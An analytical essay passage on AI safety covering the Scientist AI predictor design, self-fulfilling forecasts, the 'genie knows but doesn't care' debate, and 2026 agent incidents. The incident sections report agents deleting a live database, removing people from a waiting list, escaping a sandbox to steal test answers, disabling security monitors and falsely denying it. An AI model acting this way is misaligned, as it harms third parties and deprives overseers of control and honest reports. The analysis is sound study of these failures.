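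The same step should stop the system from picking up goals by imitation. It would treat a threat or a plea in the data as an event to explain, and the words "ignore all previous instructions" as something that somebody typed, not a command to follow.

The system might learn only who says what, and not which claims are true. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues require training to include "the claim is true" among the possible explanations whenever a record contains a claim. They expect the system to favour this kind of explanation because a single fact can explain thousands of records in many languages. This assumption still needs testing. They also specify what contextualisation must achieve but don't give a finished method for it.

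### The estimator, the generator and the harness

The program that assigns probabilities, which Fornasiere and colleagues call the *estimator*, should come as close as possible to an ideal Bayesian answer. Each possible explanation of the data gets a weight that depends on how well it fits and how short it is, with every extra bit of length halving the starting weight. The answer to a question is the weighted average of the probabilities that the explanations give. If two equally good theories remain, and a drug is certainly harmful under one and certainly harmless under the other, the estimator should answer 50% when asked whether the drug is harmful.

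Unless a question's premise is impossible, the dataset and starting weights therefore determine a single correct answer, which leaves the estimator nothing to choose. The estimator also keeps no memory between questions, so the same question always gets the same answer.

Nobody can average over every explanation, so a neural network has to approximate the result. A second component, the *generator*, proposes hypotheses and arguments. If the question is whether a theorem is true, the generator might sketch a proof, and the estimator then judges how likely each step is to hold. Fornasiere and colleagues allow the generator to produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as the estimator evaluates them fairly. They compare this to proof systems, where a simple checker can use advice from an untrusted source. The comparison is somewhat generous, because a proof checker follows fixed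 rules, while the estimator is a trained network whose neutrality is in question.

A harness, which LawZero calls a scaffold, controls what the system releases. In one of LawZero's examples, a user submits the statement that certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the estimator gives it a 55% probability. Before showing the user this estimate, the harness uses the estimator to calculate the probability of a given harm if the user sees it and if the user gets no answer. In the example, the risk from release is 30%, so the harness returns "noprediction".

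### Training without feedback from consequences

An untrained network has random settings and almost certainly no coherent goal, and the ideal Bayesian answer that it is trained to approximate has no goal either. The danger is that the network acquires one during training. LawZero tries to prevent this through *consequence invariance*, which means that nothing in the training may depend on the effects of the estimator's predictions on the world.

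This excludes reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also excludes releasing several versions and keeping the one whose forecasts came true most often, because a version can score well by influencing events. Developers may still add later events to the data for a new model, as ordinary records. But customers could bring the forbidden signal back by abandoning predictors whose published forecasts fail. The market would then select for predictors whose forecasts come true, even if they do so by influencing events.

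Bengio and colleagues state the idea mathematically and illustrate it with a number that moves one step left or right at each moment. Publishing a forecast of "right" makes a step to the right more likely, within limits. A predictor could therefore steer the number to +10 by forecasting "right" whenever it was lower and "left" whenever it was higher. A consequence-invariant predictor must treat mirror-image futures alike, so any pull to the right at +3 must come with an equal pull to the left at −3. It therefore cannot steer towards +10 from both sides. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the rule still allows steering towards zero, which is its own mirror image. They also require this symmetry only of the training process, because a half-trained predictor will inevitably make lopsided errors.

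### The safety theorem and the missing experiments

The theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that raises the risk of some named harm above a set limit even with the harness checking its answers. It has a simple form:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Suppose all possible predictors are sorted into groups with similar training error. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on whether *R* and *C* are small. According to the paper, nobody can compute either directly in practice.

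The paper argues that *R* is small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Suppose the estimator checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and gradually harming 100 users requires 100 wrongly approved replies per user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

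Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative and don't assume independence in the theorem. Without independence the figure could be very different, because a single wrong idea, such as that it is harmless to make a lonely person more dependent on the chatbot, could lead to all 10,000 approvals. If 1% of predictors had learned that idea, the share would be 1%. Bengio and colleagues answer that an error this systematic would tend to conflict with other things the predictor has learned, and training penalises such conflicts. This is plausible for crude errors, but less so for subtle ones on which the data provide little evidence.

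The case for the Scientist AI design is still almost entirely theoretical, and a search found no published experiments on it. Bengio and colleagues leave empirical validation to future work, but they suggest training many predictors and looking for dangerous ones among those with similar error. This test could refute the claim that *R* is small, by finding many dangerous predictors, but it could not prove the claim. The 2025 paper notes that researchers had tried its methods of inference only on short theories in specialised fields, with networks much smaller than leading AI models. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing power for training and evaluating core components at scale.

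### A forecast that makes itself true

Even a perfectly accurate predictor has a problem when its forecasts affect what they describe. Suppose a bank's customers read the Scientist AI's forecast of the chance of a run on the bank. If the forecast is below 30%, they stay calm and the true chance is 5%. If it is 30% or higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the true chance is 95%.

A standard way to score a forecast is to take the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a run, 0 for no run) and square it. Lower scores are better. These are the average scores:

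| Published forecast | True chance after publication | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 20% | 5% | 0.0700 |
| 50% | 95% | 0.2500 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.0475 |

Forecasts of a 5% and a 95% chance that the bank will fail are both exactly right once people have read them. They score equally well, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the forecast that leaves the bank almost certain to survive over the one that leaves it almost certain to fail.

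With slightly different numbers, the forecast that causes the disaster is the more accurate one. If the panic raised the chance of a run to 99%, a forecast of 99% would have an average error of 0.0099, about a fifth of the error for the calm forecast. A bank that is almost certain to fail is easier to predict than one that will probably survive, so a system could choose the forecast that causes the run without caring about banks. The 2025 paper warns more generally that a system that maximised the long-term accuracy of its predictions might do well by making the world more predictable.

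Consequence invariance means training never rewards the 99% forecast for coming true. But the harness still has to publish some number, and either of the two self-fulfilling numbers would be accurate once published.

### Asking about a forecast that nobody reads

One remedy is to ask how likely a run would be if the system's answer were deleted before anyone saw it, instead of asking whether there will be a run. An answer that nobody reads can't cause a panic, so this *counterfactual* question has a single correct answer. If the bank's customers would be calm without a forecast, that answer is 5%, and it remains correct after publication. Fornasiere and colleagues trace their use of counterfactuals to Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke's 2017 work on oracles.

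The remedy is less secure when there are several predictors. In an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one critic objects that counterfactual questions fail if AI systems collude. In the bank example, they could fail even without collusion. Suppose two copies of the system each forecast what would happen if their own answer were deleted but the public still read the other's. If each predicts that the other will publish 95%, both can honestly answer 95%, and the panic follows. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a forum proposal from 2019, would avoid this by asking about people who have no access to any AI oracle.

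A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it can also be wrong, or do damage, once people read it. Suppose rumours have already raised the chance of a bank run to 35%. A forecast of 35% is correct if nobody sees it, but publishing it raises the chance to 95%.

LawZero therefore uses a different counterfactual in training, the probability of the event if the system output a particular number. For the original bank, that probability is 5% for every number below 30% and 95% for every number from 30% up. Each output number has one correct probability, so the estimator cannot choose between worlds. The harness can then search for numbers that would still be correct once published. There are two, 5% and 95%.

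*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that the problem of choosing between consistent forecasts thus moves from the predictor to the harness. Bengio and colleagues want the harness to choose by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm (here, 5%). Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores the consequences and picks the forecast that commits to the least about the future. If that means the forecast closest to 50%, the rule doesn't settle the choice between 5% and 95%, because both are equally far from 50%.

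Hardly anyone would object to a rule that prevents bank runs. It is harder to write a rule for an election in which forecasting either candidate's victory would cause it. The rule then has to follow somebody's preference, though at least that preference is written down where others can read it.

Sometimes no forecast would stay correct once published. Suppose a forecast of 30% or more leads the central bank to step in, which cuts the chance of a bank run to 5%, while any lower forecast leaves it at 95%. Bengio and colleagues would then have the harness publish roughly the number with the smallest gap between the forecast and the resulting chance of a run. That number is 30%, which is 25 percentage points too high but makes a run unlikely.

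All of this depends on the system being correct about forecasts it never publishes, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring this "remains an open problem". Past data contain few cases of depositors reacting to a superhuman forecaster. Once the harness has published 5%, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had published 95%. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data, but a predictor trained on these might still be wrong about a real panic.

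The premise of a hypothetical question can also contradict what the system has learned. If the premise has probability zero, the formula for the answer divides zero by zero, and any number fits. The 2025 paper treats this as a safety problem because the design was meant to leave the system no freedom in choosing its answers. It proposes rejecting questions whose premises are impossible or extremely improbable.

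### Plans, code and harnesses

Most people would rather have a superintelligence find a cure for cancer than forecast bank runs. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* suggests asking for the least improbable scenario in which somebody discovers a cure within ten years, and then copying what the scientists in the scenario do. This resembles entering a wish into the Outcome Pump. The paper acknowledges that the system might describe a treatment that leads to a plague and kills everyone, and leave out the plague as an irrelevant detail.

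The post treats this as a minor concern, because the scenario is a guess about what ordinary researchers might do, and users can check that its probability isn't tiny. They can also ask how the treatment would affect lifespans and the environment, and expect answers that are not manipulative, though they may be mistaken. This is an improvement on a tool that chooses its explanations for their effect on the reader. Other forum members doubted the premise, because nobody knows how to build a predictor that has no concept of itself, and a predictor does better if it knows that it affects the world.

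"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" (2025) acknowledges that requests for plans could bring back some of the dangers of agents. In the online discussion, one commenter claimed that a system whose advice people follow is simply an agent. A defender of the design replied that this goes too far, because an agent selects its outputs to cause some outcome, so they depend on how people will respond, while an oracle selects its outputs for truth, whatever people do with them. The defender set aside self-fulfilling forecasts, where this distinction doesn't hold.

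Another participant asked what happens when people use an oracle in the most obvious way, by asking what code to put into a robot and then installing it. Suppose the generator writes a million programs, the estimator gives the probability that each will finish the job by noon, and the harness installs the program with the highest probability. Every probability may be accurate, but the chosen program may still drive the robot through a greenhouse. The harness makes the selection, so the estimator's neutrality doesn't prevent this damage. The estimator can also give the probability that a program will damage anything, but only if somebody has thought to ask for it.

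The harness checks only for harms its designers named. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition of harm that could withstand strong optimisation would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They argue that an imperfect definition is good enough here because it affects only the check, not the training of the estimator. This argument is reasonable when the harness releases single answers, but less reassuring when it picks the best of a million plans, because that is when gaps in the definition matter most.

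Small risks can also add up. If each released answer raises the odds of a disaster by 1%, and the effects multiply, a thousand answers raise the odds by a factor of about 21,000, from, say, one in a million to about one in 50. Bengio and colleagues recognise that approving each answer separately doesn't make the whole series safe, and suggest a total risk budget that the harness uses up as it releases answers.

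A harness can also turn the system into an agent, much as the paperclip script would have done with a text predictor. In the 2025 paper's version, a program repeatedly queries the predictor about what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, and includes the resulting observations in the next query. LawZero would rather have agency in the harness, where people can inspect the code, than hidden in a network's weights. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a milder arrangement in which an agent proposes an action such as installing a software patch, the predictor estimates the benefits and harms, and independent controls provide further checks.

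The two sides in the online discussion disagree mainly about how easily people could avoid building such an agent. The critic agrees that developers can choose to create one but isn't sure they can easily choose not to, since any regular path from an oracle's answers to the world might be enough to produce one. The defender thinks having the choice is an important advantage, and argues that a system trained on a company's share price over several years will almost certainly become a powerful agent, while one whose training judges only its answers is much less likely to.

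A third participant adds that agency is useful. If a less agentic method needs far more computing power to reach the same ability, the extra computing power might itself make agency more likely. Nobody in the discussion knew how to calculate the net effect.

### Filtering questions about agents

A harness works by asking what an agent would do, so LawZero considers forbidding such questions. Fornasiere and colleagues are optimistic that a public version of the Scientist AI would need only two restrictions. Users could ask only about facts, and they couldn't ask about the behaviour of agents. The second restriction would stop a user from asking, for example, what an expert chemist would do in their position to make LSD. Another copy of the system would filter out these questions, along with any whose answers were likely to cause serious harm.

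The rule about agents is both too weak and too strong. LawZero's toxin example mentions no expert and asks only whether certain steps would work. A user could submit one recipe after another and keep the one rated most likely to work, so most of the protection has to come from the estimate of harm. That estimate must account for earlier questions, because each recipe may look harmless alone. The estimator has no memory, but Bengio and colleagues allow the harness to include past questions when it queries the estimator about harm.

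Applied strictly, the rule would also block much of what people want to know. Predicting a bank run means predicting what depositors will do. Fornasiere and colleagues say the system should answer questions such as whether a policy will reduce carbon emissions, which depends on what companies and drivers do. A workable filter would have to allow forecasts about people in general while blocking requests for a skilled person's next step, and many questions fall between the two. For example, an answer to "Will a competent negotiator open with a threat?" is both a forecast about people and advice on how to negotiate.

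### What the design would leave unsolved

If the Scientist AI worked as intended, it would remove the danger of a predictor having its own goals. It would have no reason to flatter users, hide its knowledge or give a false answer to stay in operation. That would be a large improvement over systems that learn from human approval. It would also be better than Karnofsky's tool, because people could ask a superhuman forecaster about a plan's side effects without suspecting it of promoting the plan.

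Bengio and colleagues exclude many other dangers from their guarantee, including deliberate misuse, training data selected to cause harm, agents built on top of the predictor, and interactions between several predictors. They also admit that a network might contain information that it can't express in statements, so an honest-looking answer could still leave out something important. The harness also treats silence as the safe option, but silence is dangerous when someone needs to know whether a dam is about to fail.

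The guarantee also doesn't cover honest mistakes, because it compares the predictor with the best answer that the data support, which may be wrong. An ideal estimator given everything that chemists had published by 1930 might still have assigned only a small probability to chlorofluorocarbons damaging the atmosphere. A sufficiently cautious harness could have rejected them, but it would probably have rejected many harmless chemicals too.

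## Language models that understand the request and still grant it badly

A predictor as good as the Scientist AI would have to understand people well enough to infer what somebody probably means by a badly worded request. This raises an objection to most of the cases so far. The Outcome Pump blew up the building because it was given only a distance. A superintelligence would understand that the user wanted their mother alive, so it isn't obvious why it would grant the wish so badly.

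Until a few years ago, people could only argue about whether a system that understood a request would also carry it out well. Language models now mostly understand requests typed in plain English, and there is some evidence about how they carry them out.

### The dumb superintelligence

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Richard Loosemore attacks stories in which engineers tell an AI to make humans happy and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip despite their protests. The AI in these stories can outwit the whole human race, which would take a fine grasp of what people believe and intend, yet it can't see that "make humans happy" gives the humans some say in the matter. Loosemore asks why a machine that fails this test "like a village idiot" should pass all the others, such as noticing when somebody is about to unplug it. He calls such scenarios logically incoherent and predicts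 that a system built this way would immediately detect the fault itself.

His complaint was about consistency. Anyone who believes a machine could be absurd about happiness and brilliant about everything else has to explain how one mind could be both. He insisted that this was different from the cruder argument that an AI too dumb to understand "be friendly" must be too dumb to hurt anyone.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI published the best-known answer, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", in 2013. In it, someone summons a superintelligence, wishes for their values to be fulfilled, and ends up in a heap of ashes. The genie is intelligent enough to understand the wish and powerful enough to grant it, and nobody built it to hate the summoner. Bensinger concludes that its goals don't depend on what the summoner meant.

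A system of the kind Bensinger describes has a picture of the world, which includes facts about what people want, and an objective, which ranks outcomes and determines what the system "cares" about. Greater intelligence improves the picture but doesn't change the ranking. A 2017 research agenda from MIRI gives a human example. Natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but people who learn this still want what they wanted before and don't conclude that contraception is abhorrent.

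Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, points out that the genie in Bensinger's essay is too faithful. It maximises exactly the objective its makers gave it and disregards only what they intended by it. This is nearly the opposite of the disobedient genie that the slogan seems to describe.

Programmers might hope to solve this by telling the machine, "Once you are clever enough to know what we meant, do that instead." Bensinger replies that they would have to write this instruction too, for a young system that doesn't yet know what it refers to. So they would instead give it a test that they think indicates friendliness. If the test is slightly wrong, the mature system will fully understand the error and still apply the test.

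This answers Loosemore if the AI has a separate, written objective. Such an AI knows that people would hate the drip, but that knowledge isn't part of its objective, so there is no contradiction for it to detect. The answer is weaker against the design Loosemore proposed, in which the AI checks every plan against an enormous number of constraints drawn from context, so that its knowledge of what people want affects each choice. A commenter on Barnett's essay complains that Bensinger's argument assumes a hand-written objective, and so shows only that an AI *might* ignore what people mean. That seems right, and it makes the dispute depend on how people actually build AI.

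### Barnett's argument about specification

OpenAI trained GPT-4 on text and then on human feedback, without anyone writing an objective in the form that Bensinger had in mind. By 2023 it was answering moral questions sensibly and generally doing what its users intended. Many people concluded that MIRI had been wrong to think AI would struggle with common sense. MIRI's defenders replied that the hard part had always been getting an AI to care about what people want.

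Barnett thinks both sides overlooked a step between *understanding* human values and *caring* about them. A system may understand human values because the information is somewhere inside it, even if people can't get at it. It may also let people *specify* those values, by giving a usable answer when they ask how good an outcome is. Barnett agrees that MIRI always expected superintelligence to understand human values, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about them. He claims that MIRI also expected specification to be hard, and that GPT-4 shows it is easier than MIRI thought.

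Barnett has good evidence for the historical part of his argument. In a 2016 paper, Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he showed Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom flooding the room and called it a "pretty realistic" picture of AI. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett expected that models would soon be able to judge whether an outcome was good about as reliably as an ordinary person, and that people could use their answers as an adequate statement of human values. The complexity of human values would then mean only that an AI has to learn them, which rules out little beyond "extremely naive approaches".

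Yudkowsky gave his fullest response in a note and comments on his own essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. In the note, which he added at the top in May 2024, he complained that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that he had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. His point was about how much information has to get into what a system *wants*, and a system can know everything people value without wanting any of it. In the comments, he used 13,333 bits as an arbitrary figure for that information and said the essay doesn't rule out that entering them might be as easy as having people answer 13,333 yes-or-no questions.

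Barnett replied that he did not dispute the parable, only the larger argument that people had built on it. According to a summary he accepted as reasonably accurate, a very short message is enough to point at roughly human values if a program can contain the line "now ask GPT what is good". MIRI's side answered that "dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up" is also short, and that nobody thinks it solves anything. Other commenters found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the telephone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a model that already contains the relevant concepts could use them at every step.

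Yudkowsky also denied that anyone can simply connect a function to an AI. The function needs a physical form, such as a person who presses a button to approve each result. A system that experiments will discover that drugging the person or seizing the button works just as well. Barnett is more optimistic that supervisors can stay in control. He argues that judging an answer is usually easier than producing one, and that tools with no goals of their own can help people judge.

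Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that AI would have language skills like GPT-4's before it could match people at science in general, and he called this an update to some of their models. Barnett suspects that much of the older pessimism came from expecting those skills to arrive later. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised somebody's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder" than understanding an English sentence. If AI had come to understand language only shortly before it could control the Earth's destiny, nobody could have used that understanding to make the system safe.

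The early arrival of language skills does weaken one part of Bensinger's essay. The programmers in it had to explain friendliness to a system that didn't yet know what the word meant. Today's developers start with a model that can discuss friendliness at length before they train it to do anything, so they can aim their training at a concept it already has. They may still fail, because training a model to give answers that look friendly could produce either a model that acts on the concept or one that has learned what its judges like.

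In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett says GPT-4 may merely predict human morality without caring about it, but he finds it simpler to suppose that the training worked and generalised. He adds that this doesn't immediately imply that smarter systems will be easy to align. Others question whether the distinction between predicting and caring makes sense for a language model, since predicting what a helpful assistant would write is the same act as writing it.

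One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay proposes a way to test whether a system knows or cares. It "knows" if it acts properly when it has the right incentives, and "cares" if it also acts properly in any situation people can put it in. By that standard, a system can know without caring even if it has no inner life, and people can find this out by watching its behavior.

Barnett also asked Yudkowsky what evidence would count against his view, and suggested a model that is roughly as able as a top human at long computer tasks, lets people shut it down, and generally carries out instructions as intended, with no sign of blatant misreading or disobedience. By 2026, agents could do a good deal of long computer work, so it is possible to look at how they carry out instructions.

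### What language models read correctly

The optimists have a strong case on ordinary requests. One reader of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* writes that it "has not aged well", because even OpenAI's first instruction-following models were fairly safe oracles that gave people what they wanted, not a perverse reading of it. If asked about the burning building, a language model will say that the mother should come out alive. Models still misread requests, but mostly in ways that cause small annoyances.

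Gwern found one of these annoyances revealing. Nearly every week for about a year, Gwern asked ChatGPT for a poem that doesn't rhyme, and it nearly always rhymed. In a separate session the model could explain what rhyme is, and when criticised it could correctly point out which of its words rhymed. An older and much weaker OpenAI model, with little or no training on human feedback, wrote a bad poem about pizza that didn't rhyme, while ChatGPT rhymed throughout when given the same prompt.

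Gwern concludes that the problem wasn't a lack of intelligence, and guesses that training on human ratings made rhyming verse the safe choice. Another commenter thinks the model failed to attend to one of its constraints, as it did with puzzles about counting words. On either account, the model had the concept it needed, but the concept didn't control what it wrote. Nobody wanted this result, and OpenAI's raters presumably never meant to reward it.

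A model is more likely to lose part of a request during a long task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that earlier models sometimes treated a message sent halfway through a task as a new goal and lost track of the original request or its limits. OpenAI says the newer model handles this better. This failure is more like forgetting than misreading or indifference, because the model understood each sentence but didn't keep all of them in mind.

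Language models routinely grasp the unstated context of a request, so Raghavan and Schneier go too far in saying that AI cannot yet do this. Their better evidence is about how a model with tools behaves when it meets an obstacle.

### Four failures from 2026

Raghavan and Schneier collect three incidents in which an AI did something its user would never have wanted, and in October OpenAI published a report on another kind of incident. These incidents bear on whether a system that understands a wish will grant it well. They are not evidence that a system without goals would be dangerous, because all the systems involved were agents.

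A system might fail because it didn't understand what the person wanted, because it understood but did something else, or because it lacked a fact the person took for granted. These causes call for different remedies, but the short versions of the stories rarely distinguish them.

#### The gym class

In August, an Australian named Andrew Bird asked an AI agent to get him into a gym class that was often full. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* reports that the agent booked him months ahead, which the gym doesn't allow. He was also fourth on a waiting list for another class, and asked whether the agent could move him to the top.

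Raghavan and Schneier write that the agent got Bird into a full class by cancelling other people's reservations. In the version that Schneier (2026) quotes from Australian television in *AI Genie in the Wild*, the agent removed only one person from the waiting list. It told Bird that it had done so as a test and that he had moved from fourth to third. It couldn't put the person back when he asked.

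Bird had asked *whether* something was possible. A human assistant would probably have found out that it could be done by removing somebody else from the list, then checked with Bird before going ahead. The agent found out by doing it. Its cheerful message gives no sign that it expected him to object, and Bird wrote in his blog, quoted in OODA Loop's *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot*, that the bot "was not malicious. It was helpful." The agent seems to have misread how far his permission went, though it may instead have been indifferent to the stranger on the list. Asking it beforehand whether Bird would approve might have settled which explanation was right, but nobody seems to have done so.

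ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals agency, also pointed out that Bird had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent couldn't reverse it. A harness that required human approval before any irreversible step would have prevented the harm under either explanation.

#### The deleted database

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. In April its founder, Jer Crane, was using a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a test environment. According to Notebookcheck, the agent ran into a mismatch in its login credentials and didn't ask what to do. *AI Agent Deletes Startup's Database In 9 Seconds, Founder Says* (Global Community Weekly) quotes Crane's post as saying that the agent deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single command. At first, the most recent backup he could recover was three months old.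 The disruption lasted 30 hours. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the company has since got its data back.

Crane asked the agent why it had done this, and it wrote a confession to breaking every safety rule it had been given. The confession doesn't prove that the agent knew what it was doing and didn't care, because a language model writes such an explanation afterwards, from the record in front of it, in this case in reply to an angry question. It shows that the model can recognise a broken rule when somebody points to one, but not that the rule influenced the agent in the nine seconds before the deletion, or that the agent had worked out what its command would destroy.

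Of the four incidents, this one gives the least support to the picture of a genie that understands and doesn't care. It's hard to see what task the AI completed by deleting the database, though Raghavan and Schneier say that it completed its task in all three of their cases. The deletion looks more like a repair that went terribly wrong, and a human engineer in a hurry could have made the same mistake. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* partly blames the decision to give the agent access to the live system at all. In Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, Crane himself describes "systemic failures" by companies that connect agents to important infrastructure without checking that the connections are safe.

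#### The stolen test answers

In July, Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's openly available AI software, discovered that an intruder had carried out thousands of actions on its systems over a weekend. The intruder was a group of unreleased OpenAI models that OpenAI had been testing for hacking ability. The models got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which held the answers to the test.

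Fortune (2026) stresses that OpenAI deliberately switched off the usual safeguards and chose the goal. Scientific American describes the disclosed damage as limited and quotes a security specialist, Joshua Saxe, who calls the test "totally normal". None of this explains why the models cheated. A model asked to hack with its safeguards off could fairly infer that its developers welcomed hacking within the test, but it would have much less reason to infer that they wanted it to steal the answers, because stolen answers make the test worthless to them.

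Schneier and Raghavan, in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, say that the AI took its goal of a high score literally. On that view, the instructions were fine except for a gap like the one in Midas's wish. Others think that the models had learned during training to satisfy whatever does the grading. Adding a sentence that forbids outside help should help a lot if the problem was a literal reading. But if the models had learned to satisfy the grader, they might do so even when the user has said plainly that they want something else.

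An experiment supports the second possibility. After large-scale reinforcement learning but before any safety training, OpenAI models became more likely to follow the grader's preferences when these conflicted with the user's or developer's. This doesn't establish what happened in July, but a literal reading of the user's words can't explain the experimental result.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the affair a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at a task in ways its makers didn't intend. It also asks whether the model knew that what it was doing was wrong, and notes that OpenAI hadn't released the information needed to answer this. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* discusses other incidents that the company disclosed. Mowshowitz calls it "the most classic alignment failure of all" when models get round their restrictions to finish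 a task in a way the user obviously wouldn't want, and cites Bensinger's essay.

The comparison fits the test answers better than the gym or the database. Bensinger's genie pursues what its makers built it to pursue, regardless of what it understands. Repeatedly rewarding a model for results is one way to build in a pursuit of results. But Bensinger's programmers wrote down their mistaken objective, whereas nobody wrote "steal the answers if you can" here, so there was no line of code to find and correct.

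#### The disabled monitors

OpenAI's October report comes closest to showing what an agent took into account before it acted. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases. In the first, an agent was told not to send messages while it searched old workplace chats. Later, during a repair, it treated that instruction as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. In the second, an agent was assigned to move a program to a new version that matched a reference copy. The reference copy had no monitor, so the agent removed the monitor and then told its user that it hadn't.

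Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, so a simple lack of understanding doesn't explain their behavior well. Each read its instruction as permission to drop the safeguard. A person could make the second agent's mistake innocently, since "make it match" does imply removing whatever doesn't match. The first agent's mistake is harder to make innocently, because hardly anyone who asks for quiet during a search means that the security team should hear nothing afterward.

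The false denial is harder to explain as a misreading. It might have been an ordinary error, as when a model claims to have run a check it never ran, or the agent might have given the answer that would look best. OpenAI suggests the behaviour could be what it calls "benign" over-persistence, but says it has no "satisfying explanation" yet. The incidents happened during internal coding work, and according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), OpenAI didn't class them among its most severe.

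These agents understood enough to raise the right question, but the assigned task still outweighed everything else in their answers. This supports Bensinger's distinction, though in a milder form than he had in mind. It is also evidence against Loosemore's expectation that a capable system would notice such a conflict and resolve it sensibly, since these agents noticed it and still put the task first. How to give the user's unstated wishes more weight is a question of loyalty, which a later case in this series of genies covers.

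### The Genie coefficient

If a model can understand a request and still grant it badly, tests of understanding won't reveal the problem. In *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, Schneier and Raghavan therefore propose measuring the gap between what a user asked for, including unspoken assumptions, and what the AI did. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality. The genie coefficient has no formula yet, but the paper describes how to build the tests.

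They look for two kinds of bad behaviour. The first is taking a request too literally, which they name after Dionysus, the god who granted Midas his wish. For example, a user asks for help with spam calls, and the agent changes the user's phone number. The second is taking a harmful shortcut, which they name after the golem of Prague. The agent achieves exactly what the user wanted but harms someone else in the process, for instance by posing as millions of buyers to get one concert ticket. A single task can go wrong in both ways.

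The definition of a golem case excludes plain failures, such as an agent fetching the second quarter's figures instead of the third's, and cases where an outsider has tricked the agent. By these rules, the stolen test answers and the waiting list are clear golem cases, but the deleted database may not be.

They borrow the law's *reasonable person* to decide what a request meant, asking whether the system did what such a person would have taken the user to want. This needs human judges, but it fits the way people already handle unclear instructions, and nobody has to write out the exceptions beforehand. The standard works best on errands, because the judge has to recognise a bad result on seeing it. A reasonable person can see what is wrong with cancelling a phone plan to save money, but can't easily tell whether a superhuman plan for a region's water supply does what the user wanted.

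Schneier and Raghavan want to judge an agent by its worst behaviour and to weight each failure by the harm it would do. Suppose one agent misreads one request in 20, at a cost of £10 each time, and another misreads one in 1,000, at a cost of £100,000 each time. Counting failures would make the first agent look 50 times worse, but its failures cost an average of 50 pence per request, compared with £100 for the second.

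The second agent would also look perfect in most short trials. A tester who made a hundred ordinary requests would have less than a 10% chance of seeing its flaw, and would need to make about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This is presumably why the proposal calls for tasks with a built-in temptation, including some that no one can complete honestly. Testers would run the same model in several harnesses that give it more or less freedom, to learn which restrictions help. They would also score how much useful work the agent does, since otherwise it could earn a perfect mark by refusing everything or asking endless questions.

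Readers saw two difficulties with the proposal. The first is that it relies on a walled-off copy of a real system in which the agent can misbehave safely, but the models that broke into Hugging Face had started out in a test environment that was also supposed to be walled off. The second concerns blame. Schneier and Raghavan suggest that users should be responsible for the plain intent of their request, but that if the AI betrays the request's reasonable meaning, the misbehaviour is the AI's and not the user's. One reader replied that anybody who chooses an unreliable tool is responsible for what it does, much as a builder would be for a bridge made of bad steel.

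### How often agents cheat

Single incidents don't show how common the behaviour is, and the available counts differ enormously. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. It counted three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, or about one incident per 47,000 runs. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* also reports the three incidents.

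The UK's AI Security Institute got a much higher figure from an accident in its own tests, run from 25 to 28 July with the models' safety filters off. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes the institute's technical paper on them. In 122 attempts at two hacking challenges, the institute found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet, aimed at what were in practice real people and organisations. None of these actions succeeded, and the institute knows of no harm.

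Nineteen in 122 is about one in six, over 7,000 times Anthropic's rate. Most of this gap probably comes from what each organisation counted. Anthropic counted successful intrusions across a very large and varied set of runs, whereas the institute counted attempts, all of which failed, on two challenges that invited hacking. Neither figure is a good guide to how an agent would behave when asked to tidy a spreadsheet. But even the lower rate would matter if it carried over to everyday work, because a million runs a day would then produce about 21 intrusions daily.

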